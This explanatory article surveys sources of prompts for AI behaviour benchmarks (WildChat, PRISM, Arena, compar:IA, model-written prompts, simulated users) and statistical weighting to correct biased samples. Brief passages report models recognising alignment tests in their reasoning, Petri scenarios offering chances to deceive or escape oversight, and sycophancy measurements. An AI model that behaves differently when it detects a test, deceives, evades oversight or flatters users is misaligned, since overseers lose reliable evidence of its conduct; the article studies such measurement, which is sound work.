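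A model may also recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. The researchers used an automatic monitor to check GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit mentions of being in an alignment test. It found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It found none in the coding and mathematics tests, although the other copy had easily identified those as tests.

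### Repeating the forecasts with WildChat

To test WildChat as a substitute for private logs, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They then compared the misbehaviour rates in these replies with those in real use after each model's release.

The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast wrong by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or about 4. That is surprisingly accurate for forecasts based on conversations that were two or three years old. Scores on OpenAI's difficult prompts would be far less accurate if treated as rates of real failures. For harassment by GPT-5.4, the score would have been wrong by a factor of about 330.

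WildChat was less useful for choosing between similar models. Predictions based on it about which of two GPT-5 models would do better on a particular kind of failure were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right half the time.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a wider version of the experiment, with two more OpenAI models (o3 and GPT-5) and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The rates in WildChat and in real use correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about eleven of the true rate. WildChat can therefore distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but when the forecast is 30 per 100,000, the true rate could easily be 10 or 100.

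The forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of only 3.6 times that they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two averages presumably treat extreme misses differently. Errors in the agentic categories were also significantly larger on a separate statistical measure, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

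About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few people in 2023 could ask a chatbot to work through a folder of files, so the log is of little use for studying failures in such tasks.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations. Petri deliberately creates high-stakes situations, such as opportunities to deceive people or escape oversight.

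Eleven models appeared in both rankings, in almost the same order. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means identical order, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. This is surprising because one set of prompts came from ordinary users and the other from an automated search for problematic behaviour.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results. Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also behave well in dangerous ones, in which case WildChat measures more than everyday behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common problems that both methods can detect, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. The agreement would then be little evidence about rare, high-stakes failures. They don't know which is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for deception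 and for ordinary errors would help to decide.

The age of the models could also contribute. If newer models do better on both tests, the tests will rank a mix of old and new models similarly, even if they rank models released at the same time differently. This may partly explain why WildChat matched Petri on 96% of pairs but predicted real use correctly in only 63.9% of comparisons between GPT-5 models. The first figure comes from comparing very different models on overall scores, and the second from comparing closely related models on individual categories.

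Another concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

All of the comparisons with real use come from OpenAI and concern its own models. WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so Williams and colleagues say it may predict failures less well for other companies' products. Neither group tested forum posts. WildChat's users were writing to a chatbot for their own purposes, and nobody chose their messages for being dramatic or popular, so WildChat's success is not evidence that prompts harvested from forums can predict real failure rates. OpenAI could test this by running the same experiment with prompts from r/AmItheAsshole or INTIMA and comparing the failure rates with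 those in its private logs.

### How quickly prompts change

A chat log that represented users well when researchers collected it can become unrepresentative as people find new uses for chatbots. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* measures this change by dividing about a year of English-language WildChat conversation openings into twelve periods and comparing them using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 (very different) to 1 (very similar). Randomly drawn sets scored 0.96 on average, while sets from different periods scored 0.54.

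Prompts from different places differed even more, with an average score of 0.05 for locations such as California and Paris. Some of this could be due to a few people sending the same template many times, as heavy users in the study often did. When the researchers read a small number of typical prompts, the later ones tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions about format. A benchmark built from short, casual opening messages from early 2023 would therefore test a style of request that may have since become less common.

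New products can change prompts quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to create, analyse or find images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026. The original WildChat can't be used to test how a model responds when someone uploads a photograph of a rash. The users have also changed, with people over 35 now sending a larger share of messages than a year ago in almost every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points.

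For tests of companionship and sycophancy, the growth of personal conversations may matter most. In the Australian part of WildChat, Ma and colleagues found that self-expression mostly made up less than 10% of conversations in 2023 and 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. A rise this steep could reflect a change in who used the service more than a change in people's habits, especially if a few people began using it heavily.

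Logs that cover the same people for longer can help to separate these explanations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), not to be confused with the study by Chatterji and colleagues, analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, conversations that combined a personal disclosure with a practical request grew to at least a fifth of use. Because the donors chose to take part, they may not resemble other users in their countries. But they supplied an average of about 160 conversations each, so researchers could check whether individuals had become more open or newer users were more open from the start.

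Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that, for the typical category, they varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed the model's background instructions during these periods, so users' prompts may not be the only cause. The researchers suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks instead of the previous model's entire time in service. This would follow current use more closely, but a sample from August could miss the students who return in September.

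## Prompts written on request, by people and by models

People write forum posts and everyday chatbot messages for their own reasons. A benchmark builder can instead request prompts by paying people to write them, inviting volunteers to try out models, or instructing a language model to write them. This gives the builder more control over who writes. But people who write on request may raise subjects they would never have taken to a chatbot otherwise, so the request can bias the prompts.

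### Paying people to talk to chatbots

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of careful recruitment. The researchers used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. In late 2023, these participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models and continued with the one they rated highest.

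For the UK and the US, the researchers recruited samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some differences from recent census figures remained. They ran separate studies in 33 other countries, with quotas to stop the places with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

A Prolific sample matched to a census is still not a probability sample, because Prolific's members chose to sign up. A 60-year-old who earns money from online studies may use chatbots differently from other people of that age. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' incentives may differ from those of the wider population.

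Each participant was supposed to have two conversations of each of three types:

- **Unguided:** about anything at all
- **Values guided:** about something important to them or that represented their values
- **Controversy guided:** about something people in their community, culture or country would disagree on

These instructions strongly affected what people wrote. The researchers used software to group the opening messages into 22 topics. The type of conversation was significantly related to every topic except climate change. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more often in controversy-guided conversations, relationships and religion in values-guided ones, and recipes and travel in unguided ones. Participants' characteristics had a less consistent effect. After the researchers accounted for conversation type, 11% of the possible links between a characteristic and a topic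 were significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance.

The instructions also affected which models did well. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked highly in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The same people took part in both, so the difference probably came from what they discussed.

### A sample of people is not a sample of messages

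Even if PRISM's American participants matched the US population perfectly, their messages would not match the messages Americans send to chatbots, partly because some people use chatbots far more than others. About 7% of PRISM's participants said they used language models every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. If we assume 30 conversations a month for a daily user, four for a weekly user and one for a monthly user, daily users would have about two-thirds of the conversations. In PRISM they supplied only about 7%, because everyone had the same quota.

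Equal quotas may still be right when a builder wants to know how well a model serves different people, since there is then good reason to count each person equally. Finding out how often failures occur requires counting conversations.

The other reason is that participants wrote their messages for the study. The unguided conversations are probably the closest to ordinary use, but few people in a paid session will happen to need help that day with a real problem, such as a quarrel with their brother. The study's rules also affected the length of the conversations. Participants had to write at least one follow-up message, and the researchers asked them to vary the number of turns between two and ten and instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words. A benchmark builder could avoid much of this by recruiting people as PRISM did and then asking them to share conversations they had already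 had.

### Crowdworkers who let AI write for them

People who are paid to write prompts may use AI to write them. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in mid-2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for paid online tasks.

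The Prolific group had only 50 people, so the true figure there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The gap between the two sites is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not entirely reflect a difference in AI use. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Some may also have said they used AI because they were clicking at random.

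The suspected AI answers to one open question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the other answers. The suspected AI answers covered more themes but were more similar to one another. If crowdworkers used AI when asked to write test prompts, the benchmark's builder would get long, thorough and rather similar messages, and might present them as examples of how people write.

Simple precautions against AI use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use when they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. In addition, 29.4% of responses were of very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

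Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. The rest may have received no such answers or may not have noticed them. Among the 44, 57% had excluded such answers, but 14% had kept some without any special treatment, so some datasets described as human-written probably contain AI text. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

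PRISM discouraged AI-written answers, and a live conversation gives participants less reason to use AI than a long questionnaire does. Anyone repeating the study today would still be wise to record when participants paste text.

### Volunteers who come to test models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, relies on volunteers. A visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names, and the votes determine the rankings on a public leaderboard.

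The "real queries" compared earlier with AdvBench and HarmBench come from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a chat log from the same website. It contains a million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses, held between April and August 2023. Visitors could also chat with a single model, so not every conversation was a comparison. Almost half of the million conversations were with Vicuna-13B, from the family of models that the site offered by default.

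Zheng and colleagues describe the users as mostly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. Coding and software were the most common subjects, and scripts appeared to have submitted some groups of nearly identical prompts in bulk. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

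A benchmark builder who samples conversations with only one model in the log may also get a very different picture of what visitors asked for. OpenAI's moderation software flagged something the user wrote in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, but in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. People who wanted explicit material may have sought out a model that would provide it, or a few heavy users may account for the difference.

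Visitors to Arena also repeat themselves and one another. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts differed substantially from every prompt on earlier days. The repeats included greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, and questions that language models are known to get wrong, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", which became especially common in the week of an update to GPT-4o.

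Greetings are common in ordinary chat logs too, but people who ask about "strawberry" already know the answer and want to see whether the model gets it right. Companies can prepare their models for such questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. It also reports that when researchers trained a small model on increasing amounts of Arena data, the model's win rate on Arena test prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

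France's government runs a similar site, compar:IA, for French speakers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts by February 2026, about 89% of them in French. The collection is therefore valuable for testing models in French, which is scarce in other public collections.

The site's developers acknowledge its biases. Users choose to take part and tend to be interested in AI already. They may come to test the models, and write shorter, simpler prompts than they would for a real task. They also know the site may publish what they write, which discourages questions about confidential work. The site collects no information about age, education or occupation, so nobody can weight the prompts to match the French population.

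Termignon and colleagues suggest that the prompts record spontaneous public interest because contributors received no payment or prizes. This is doubtful for some prompts, because schools and universities use the site widely, and a pupil who tries it in class is following a teacher's instructions. Science, technology and education together account for about 32% of the assigned topics, and the developers think this share may reflect educational use.

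The privacy filter could matter more for tests of personal advice. If software detects personal data anywhere in a conversation, the site withholds the whole conversation from the public dataset. This removes only about 5% of conversations, but someone asking about a divorce is presumably much more likely to mention names and places than someone asking about photosynthesis.

### Voters whose standards change

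Volunteers on these sites also judge the replies, and their standards can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

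The rise might have occurred because people became stricter or started asking harder questions. It remained when the researchers controlled for the prompt's language, subject and estimated difficulty, and it also appeared when they followed the same internet addresses over time. However, their data did not include the text of the prompts, so less obvious changes in what people asked could still have contributed.

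When voters did prefer one model, the stronger one won at about the same rate throughout 2024. Comparisons between models were therefore more stable than judgments of whether a reply was good enough. If a benchmark uses one group of people to grade a model in 2023 and another to grade its replacement in 2024, the new model could look worse only because the second group expects more. Chen and colleagues recommend having people judge some unchanged models in each period as a reference.

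### What model-written prompts inherit

Language models can write thousands of prompts in an afternoon. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic established this approach in 2022 with "model-written evaluations", in which a researcher describes a behaviour and a language model writes questions to test for it. The researcher can start from a list of categories, a persona or existing text, and each starting point biases the questions in its own way.

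Prompts written from a list of categories miss whatever the list misses, and they usually cover each category equally, as in INTIMA. Templates limit the prompts further, to variations on a small set of scenarios. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of judgment errors in language models, used 20 to 40 scenarios that researchers wrote by hand for each type of error, and software varied the details to produce 500 to 1,000 prompts.

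Prompts from the same template are not independent evidence, because a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on others. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. If *n* prompts come from templates with *m* versions each, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same template, the prompts are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

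independent ones. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 prompts from 25 templates, with 40 versions of each, and the correlation is 0.3. The 1,000 prompts would be worth about 79 independent ones. If every version of a template gave the same result, they would be worth only 25.

A persona is a short description of an imagined user, such as a retired nurse who distrusts banks. The model has to invent everything else and may rely on stereotypes. Detailed personas can still be useful. In maths tutoring tests for *SimulatorArena* (2025), adding profiles of users' knowledge and writing style raised the correlation between simulated and human judgments of AI tutors from 0.61 to 0.77. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

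A model can also write prompts based on existing text, such as forum posts or documents. These prompts leave out whatever the source leaves out, and they are written in the model's style. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents to answer questions. Real users' queries averaged 7 words, and model-written ones 10 to 20. Having a language model expand each query before searching improved coverage by 32.9 percentage points on one set of model-written queries, but by 14.2 points on real ones. A company relying on the model-written queries would have greatly overestimated how much query expansion helped real users.

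*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found that model-written questions were spread across a whole collection of pages, while real users mostly needed a few of them. A system that returned the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the model-written ones. Behaviour benchmarks may differ in the same way if a model writes evenly about every kind of personal problem while real users mostly ask about a few.

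Real messages are not always more varied than synthetic ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) sampled WildChat users, with each user equally likely to be picked, and found that the sample was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many users discussed only coding. Synthetic prompts may therefore be better for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur.

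Model-written prompts can also sound artificial. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes this criticism of existing bias tests. Many models can recognise when they are being tested, and unnatural wording might help them do so.

### Simulated users in longer conversations

Benchmark builders who test a model over several turns often have another language model play the user. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The same AI agent provided the customer service in both cases.

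The simulated customers were generally easier to deal with, as they tended to give more details at the start and complain less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people themselves, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following instructions. The human participants were paid to play a role, so customers whose flights had really been cancelled might be harder still to deal with.

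Simulated users differ from people even when they have realistic goals. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users. They grouped the conversations by user behaviour, such as how much background the user gave and how the user responded to the assistant. They then compared how common each type of behaviour was between the real and simulated conversations, using a measure that is zero when both sets have the same mix.

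Two sets of similar real conversations scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most realistic simulators, scored 0.246 and 0.466. The simulators missed some common behaviours and added others that people rarely showed. Combining two simulators with different tendencies gave a more realistic mix than either alone, so a builder with a limited budget might benefit more from adding a second simulator than from generating more conversations with the first.

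For tests of sycophancy, it is especially important that simulated users disagree at realistic times. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's position. A simulator, GPT-6 Luna, then wrote its own version of the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the simulator pushed back after 27.1% of both. Its behaviour depended much more on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model:

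| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user and is right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user and is wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user's view and is right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user's view and is wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row is the most worrying for a sycophancy test. When the assistant wrongly agreed with a real user, the user rarely objected. The simulator objected more than half the time, often by correcting the claim it was supposed to believe. In a longer test, the simulator might lead a sycophantic model to correct its mistake, while a real user and the same model might go on agreeing.

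Huang concludes that such a simulator applies pressure mainly when the model is wrong, and so tests fact-checking more than resistance to social pressure. After correct challenges, though, the simulator pushed back about as often as real users did. A test that looks only at whether a model abandons correct answers might therefore be fairly realistic in this respect, but one that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would be less realistic, because the simulator often gives the model good reason to change its answer.

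The result also depends on the simulator. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to the difference between challenges and endorsements much as people did, but it pushed back more than twice as often as people did after both. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs without making it more sensitive to whether the assistant had disagreed. FIGS and other benchmarks that use simulated users would be more convincing if their builders compared their chosen simulator with real users in this way.

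### Matching the averages but missing the people

Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes, half supports stricter immigration rules, and all four combinations of views are equally common. A model asked to imagine members of this population might produce only people who support higher taxes and oppose stricter rules, and an equal number who oppose higher taxes and support stricter rules. The share supporting each policy would be correct, but half of the real population would hold a combination of views that none of the imagined people hold.

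Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure of this problem called the respondent coverage gap. They gave six language models descriptions of Americans with particular characteristics, and had the models answer 100 questions from each of two surveys as those people. For every real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar generated one, based on all their answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people who are hardest to match, and divided it by the same figure for distances between real respondents:

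coverage gap = distance to the nearest generated person / distance to the nearest other real person

A value of 1 means that the generated people cover the population as well as another sample of real people would.

| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with averages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
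| Each answer drawn separately at random | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers are related | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The language models did worse than a method that drew each answer separately from the real respondents' answers, ignoring any connection between a person's views. Using real answers gave this method an advantage, but a gap remained even after the researchers corrected the language models' answers to match the real distribution for every question. Generating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 generated people for every 100 real ones, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

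Synthetic test prompts could have the same problem. A set might have the right shares of religious users, older users and users who want romantic role-play, but include nobody who is all three. If a model fails mainly with unusual combinations like this, the benchmark would miss the failure.

We don't yet know how often this happens. Kumagae and Kaneko studied answers to fixed questions in two American surveys, whereas a prompt is free text that may reveal very little about its writer. Mehri and colleagues' study is more relevant because it found that simulators miss behaviours seen in real conversations, but it covered only coding and writing.

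A benchmark builder could adapt the measure by comparing each chat log message's distance to the nearest synthetic prompt with its distance to the nearest message from another real user. The builder could then read the messages with the poorest synthetic matches to see what the generator missed, and run the model on them to see whether the omission affected the score.

### The four sources compared

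At £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, PRISM's 1,500 participants would have earned about £16,000 in total, or roughly £2 per conversation. Model-written prompts cost far less, but they are not sampled from real use. Even when a researcher can calculate how likely a model was to generate a particular prompt, that probability does not show how likely a user is to send it.

| | Online communities | Chat logs | Recruited people | Language models |
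|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People covered** | Members who choose to post | Users of particular services whose chats are eligible or shared | Panel members who accept the task, with quotas if the builder wants them | No real people directly |
| **Wording** | Written for other people, often with a full account of events | Real messages, usually with the earlier turns | Real messages to a chatbot, but influenced by the instructions | Often longer, more polite and more complete than real messages |
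| **Rare risks** | Many examples of problems that people notice and discuss | Few examples unless the log is very large or the builder oversamples | Few examples, and asking people to relive a crisis may be unethical | As many as the builder wants, but only of risks the builder or model thinks of |
| **Privacy** | Public posts, whose authors may not expect this use | Highly sensitive, and filters may remove personal conversations | Consent in advance, which may make people less open | Little risk unless the source text contains personal details |
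| **Cost** | Low | Low for public logs, while private logs are mostly closed to outsiders | High | Very low, plus the cost of checking realism |
| **Known chances of selection** | Only for the builder's own sampling steps | Yes for random draws from eligible chats, but not for users' decisions to share | Not for opt-in panels such as Prolific, but possible with a probability sample | None that relate to real use |

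## Correcting a biased set of prompts by weighting

A benchmark builder with an unbalanced set of prompts may be able to correct the score without collecting more prompts, by weighting the existing ones to match known shares of the target population.

Suppose a benchmark builder collects 400 prompts about personal problems. Heavy users, who talk to the chatbot for hours a day, wrote 320 of them (80%), and occasional users wrote the other 80. In real use, heavy users account for only 5% of such conversations. The model fails on 40% of the heavy users' prompts (128) and 10% of the occasional users' prompts (8). The raw failure rate is therefore 136 out of 400, or 34%.

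### Two ways to calculate a weighted rate

In post-stratification, the builder sorts the prompts into groups, measures the failure rate in each and combines the rates using the groups' real shares. With *w* for a group's share of real use and *m* for its measured failure rate,

weighted rate = Σ (*w* × *m*) = 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%

The earlier example of flagged conversations used inverse-probability weighting, which divides each prompt's result by its chance of selection. With *N* conversations in the population, *π* for a prompt's chance of selection, and *y* equal to 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise,

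weighted rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*/*π*)

Suppose there are 1 million conversations, 50,000 from heavy users and 950,000 from occasional users. Each prompt from a heavy user then represents about 156 conversations, and each prompt from an occasional user represents 11,875. The 128 failures on heavy users' prompts represent 20,000 conversations, and the 8 on occasional users' prompts represent 95,000. The total is 115,000 failures in 1 million conversations, or 11.5% again.

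The two methods give the same result here because the builder worked out the chances of selection from the group sizes. In a probability sample, the researcher knows the chances in advance, and the estimate is right on average over repeated samples. With harvested prompts, the builder can only estimate these chances and hope that everyone in a group was equally likely to be included.

### What uneven weights cost

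In the weighted score, each occasional user's prompt counts 76 times as much as each heavy user's prompt. The result depends almost entirely on 80 prompts, so it is much less precise than one would expect from a sample of 400. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

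Here it is about 89. The weighted estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 5% to 18%.

Collecting more posts from heavy users would not help. Even with 320,000 of their prompts, the effective sample size would still be 89, but another 80 prompts from occasional users would raise it to about 177. A builder who knows each group's real share in advance should therefore collect prompts from the scarce group first.

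Large weights can make an estimate unstable, as with importance sampling. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) describes this as a well-known weakness of inverse-probability weighting. A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. If the builder let an occasional user's prompt count only 16 times as much as a heavy user's, the effective sample size would rise to about 123, but the estimate would also rise to 16% because the cap brings back part of the original bias.

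### What weighting takes for granted

Weighting corrects the bias only if the sample includes every relevant group and, within each group, the AI responds to the sampled prompts as it would to the missing ones.

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no prompts in the set. Suppose a fifth of the conversations come from people who don't write in English, and none of them post on the forum. The 11.5% failure rate then describes only the other four-fifths of conversations. The rate across all conversations could be from 9.2%, if the model never fails with the missing group, to 29.2%, if it always does.

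Prompts within a group can also be unusual. Someone who seldom uses a chatbot but writes a forum post about it may well have had a remarkable conversation. Suppose nearly all occasional users never post, and the model fails in 4% of their conversations instead of 10%. The true rate is then

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.8%

The weighted rate is about twice the true rate of 5.8%, and nothing in the 400 prompts would reveal the error. As *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* points out, researchers can't check their assumptions about selection from the graded sample alone. With only 80 prompts from occasional users, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true rate. With ten times as many prompts of both kinds, the margin would shrink to about 2 points and no longer include it.

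Smaller groups can make the assumption more plausible. The builder might separate occasional users who want reassurance from those who want information. But 80 prompts divided into 20 groups leave an average of four in each, too few to measure a failure rate.

### What pollsters have learned

Pollsters can test weighting because official statistics give the right answers to some of their questions. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared results from more than 30,000 interviews, drawn from three online panels of volunteers, with 24 official benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. Before weighting, the estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best procedure reduced this to about 6 points, so around 70% of the bias remained.

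The choice of characteristics mattered more than the statistical method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographics reduced the average error by another 1.4 points. Raking, the simplest method, adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each characteristic in turn, and more elaborate methods never improved on it by more than 0.3 points. The political characteristics were most useful for questions about political engagement, where weighting cut the error from 22.3 points to 10.6. They made estimates about personal finances slightly worse.

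The characteristics with the best official figures may not be the ones that matter most for weighting a benchmark. Age and sex are easy to look up, but a sycophancy rate probably depends more on how often people ask for reassurance, which no census records.

Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, applied the same weighting to three opt-in samples and three panels recruited by random sampling. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. However, the random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within about 3.

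Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from bogus respondents, who answer without reading and tend to say yes to everything. Many of them claim to be young or Hispanic, and the errors for those groups were especially large. Weighting by age can't fix this, because it counts a bogus respondent who claims to be 25 as a real 25-year-old. A builder who weights forum posts by their authors' stated ages takes a similar risk.

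Removing one source of error can make an estimate worse. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined a poll of 11,114 people taken just after the 2024 US presidential election. The weighted results had Trump and Harris tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. When Mercer removed people who had failed trap questions, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station, Harris led by 3 points. Harris voters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and this had been hidden because the bogus ones disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump.

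The same thing could happen with the 400 prompts. Suppose forum-style wording had halved the model's failure rates, from 80% to 40% for heavy users and from 20% to 10% for occasional users. The true overall rate would be 23%. The raw 34% would be 11 points too high and the weighted 11.5% would be 11.5 points too low, so weighting would have brought the builder no closer to the true rate.

### The Xbox election polls

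Weighting can work very well in favourable conditions. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, polled users of the Xbox games console during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unweighted answers suggested that Mitt Romney, who lost the election, would win by a landslide.

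Wang and colleagues divided the electorate by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 groups. Each group had only about two respondents on average, too few to average reliably. They therefore used multilevel regression, a statistical model that estimates support in each group partly from similar groups, and then weighted the groups using 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. Their estimate for women aged 65 and over, a group unlikely to be reached through a games console, was within a point of the 2012 exit poll.

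The researchers had asked each person about their party and previous vote, which predict the next vote very well, and exit polls showed how common each answer was among voters. In 2012, Xbox users who had voted for Obama in 2008 probably voted much like his other 2008 voters. For behaviour benchmarks, nobody has found a characteristic of prompts that predicts a model's failures nearly as well and whose share in real use is also known.

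Elections may also be an unusually easy case. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a 2013 task force of American pollsters, which concluded that non-random samples had often worked well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear in other areas.

Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox polls for party and found that much of the apparent movement in opinion came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. A benchmark builder who collects prompts from a forum every year could see a similar false trend. If a scandal about chatbots flattering users leads more people to post their worst examples, a model's score could rise even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

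### Weighting in AI evaluation

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to give an AI benchmark a realistic mix of questions. It extracted 2 million user queries from a huge collection of web pages and matched them to the most similar questions in a pool of 18 existing ability tests, which already had answers. Topics that were common in the queries were therefore common in the benchmark too. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.93 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, and a harder version reached 0.96.

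Matching restores the shares of topics, but it can't supply a kind of question that the pool lacks. The procedure picks the nearest available question even if it isn't very near. A request for help with a breakup might be matched to a multiple-choice question about social situations, and the model's success on that question is weak evidence of the advice it would give. The high correlations are also for rankings of ability, so they don't show that the method would give accurate failure rates or work for behaviour.

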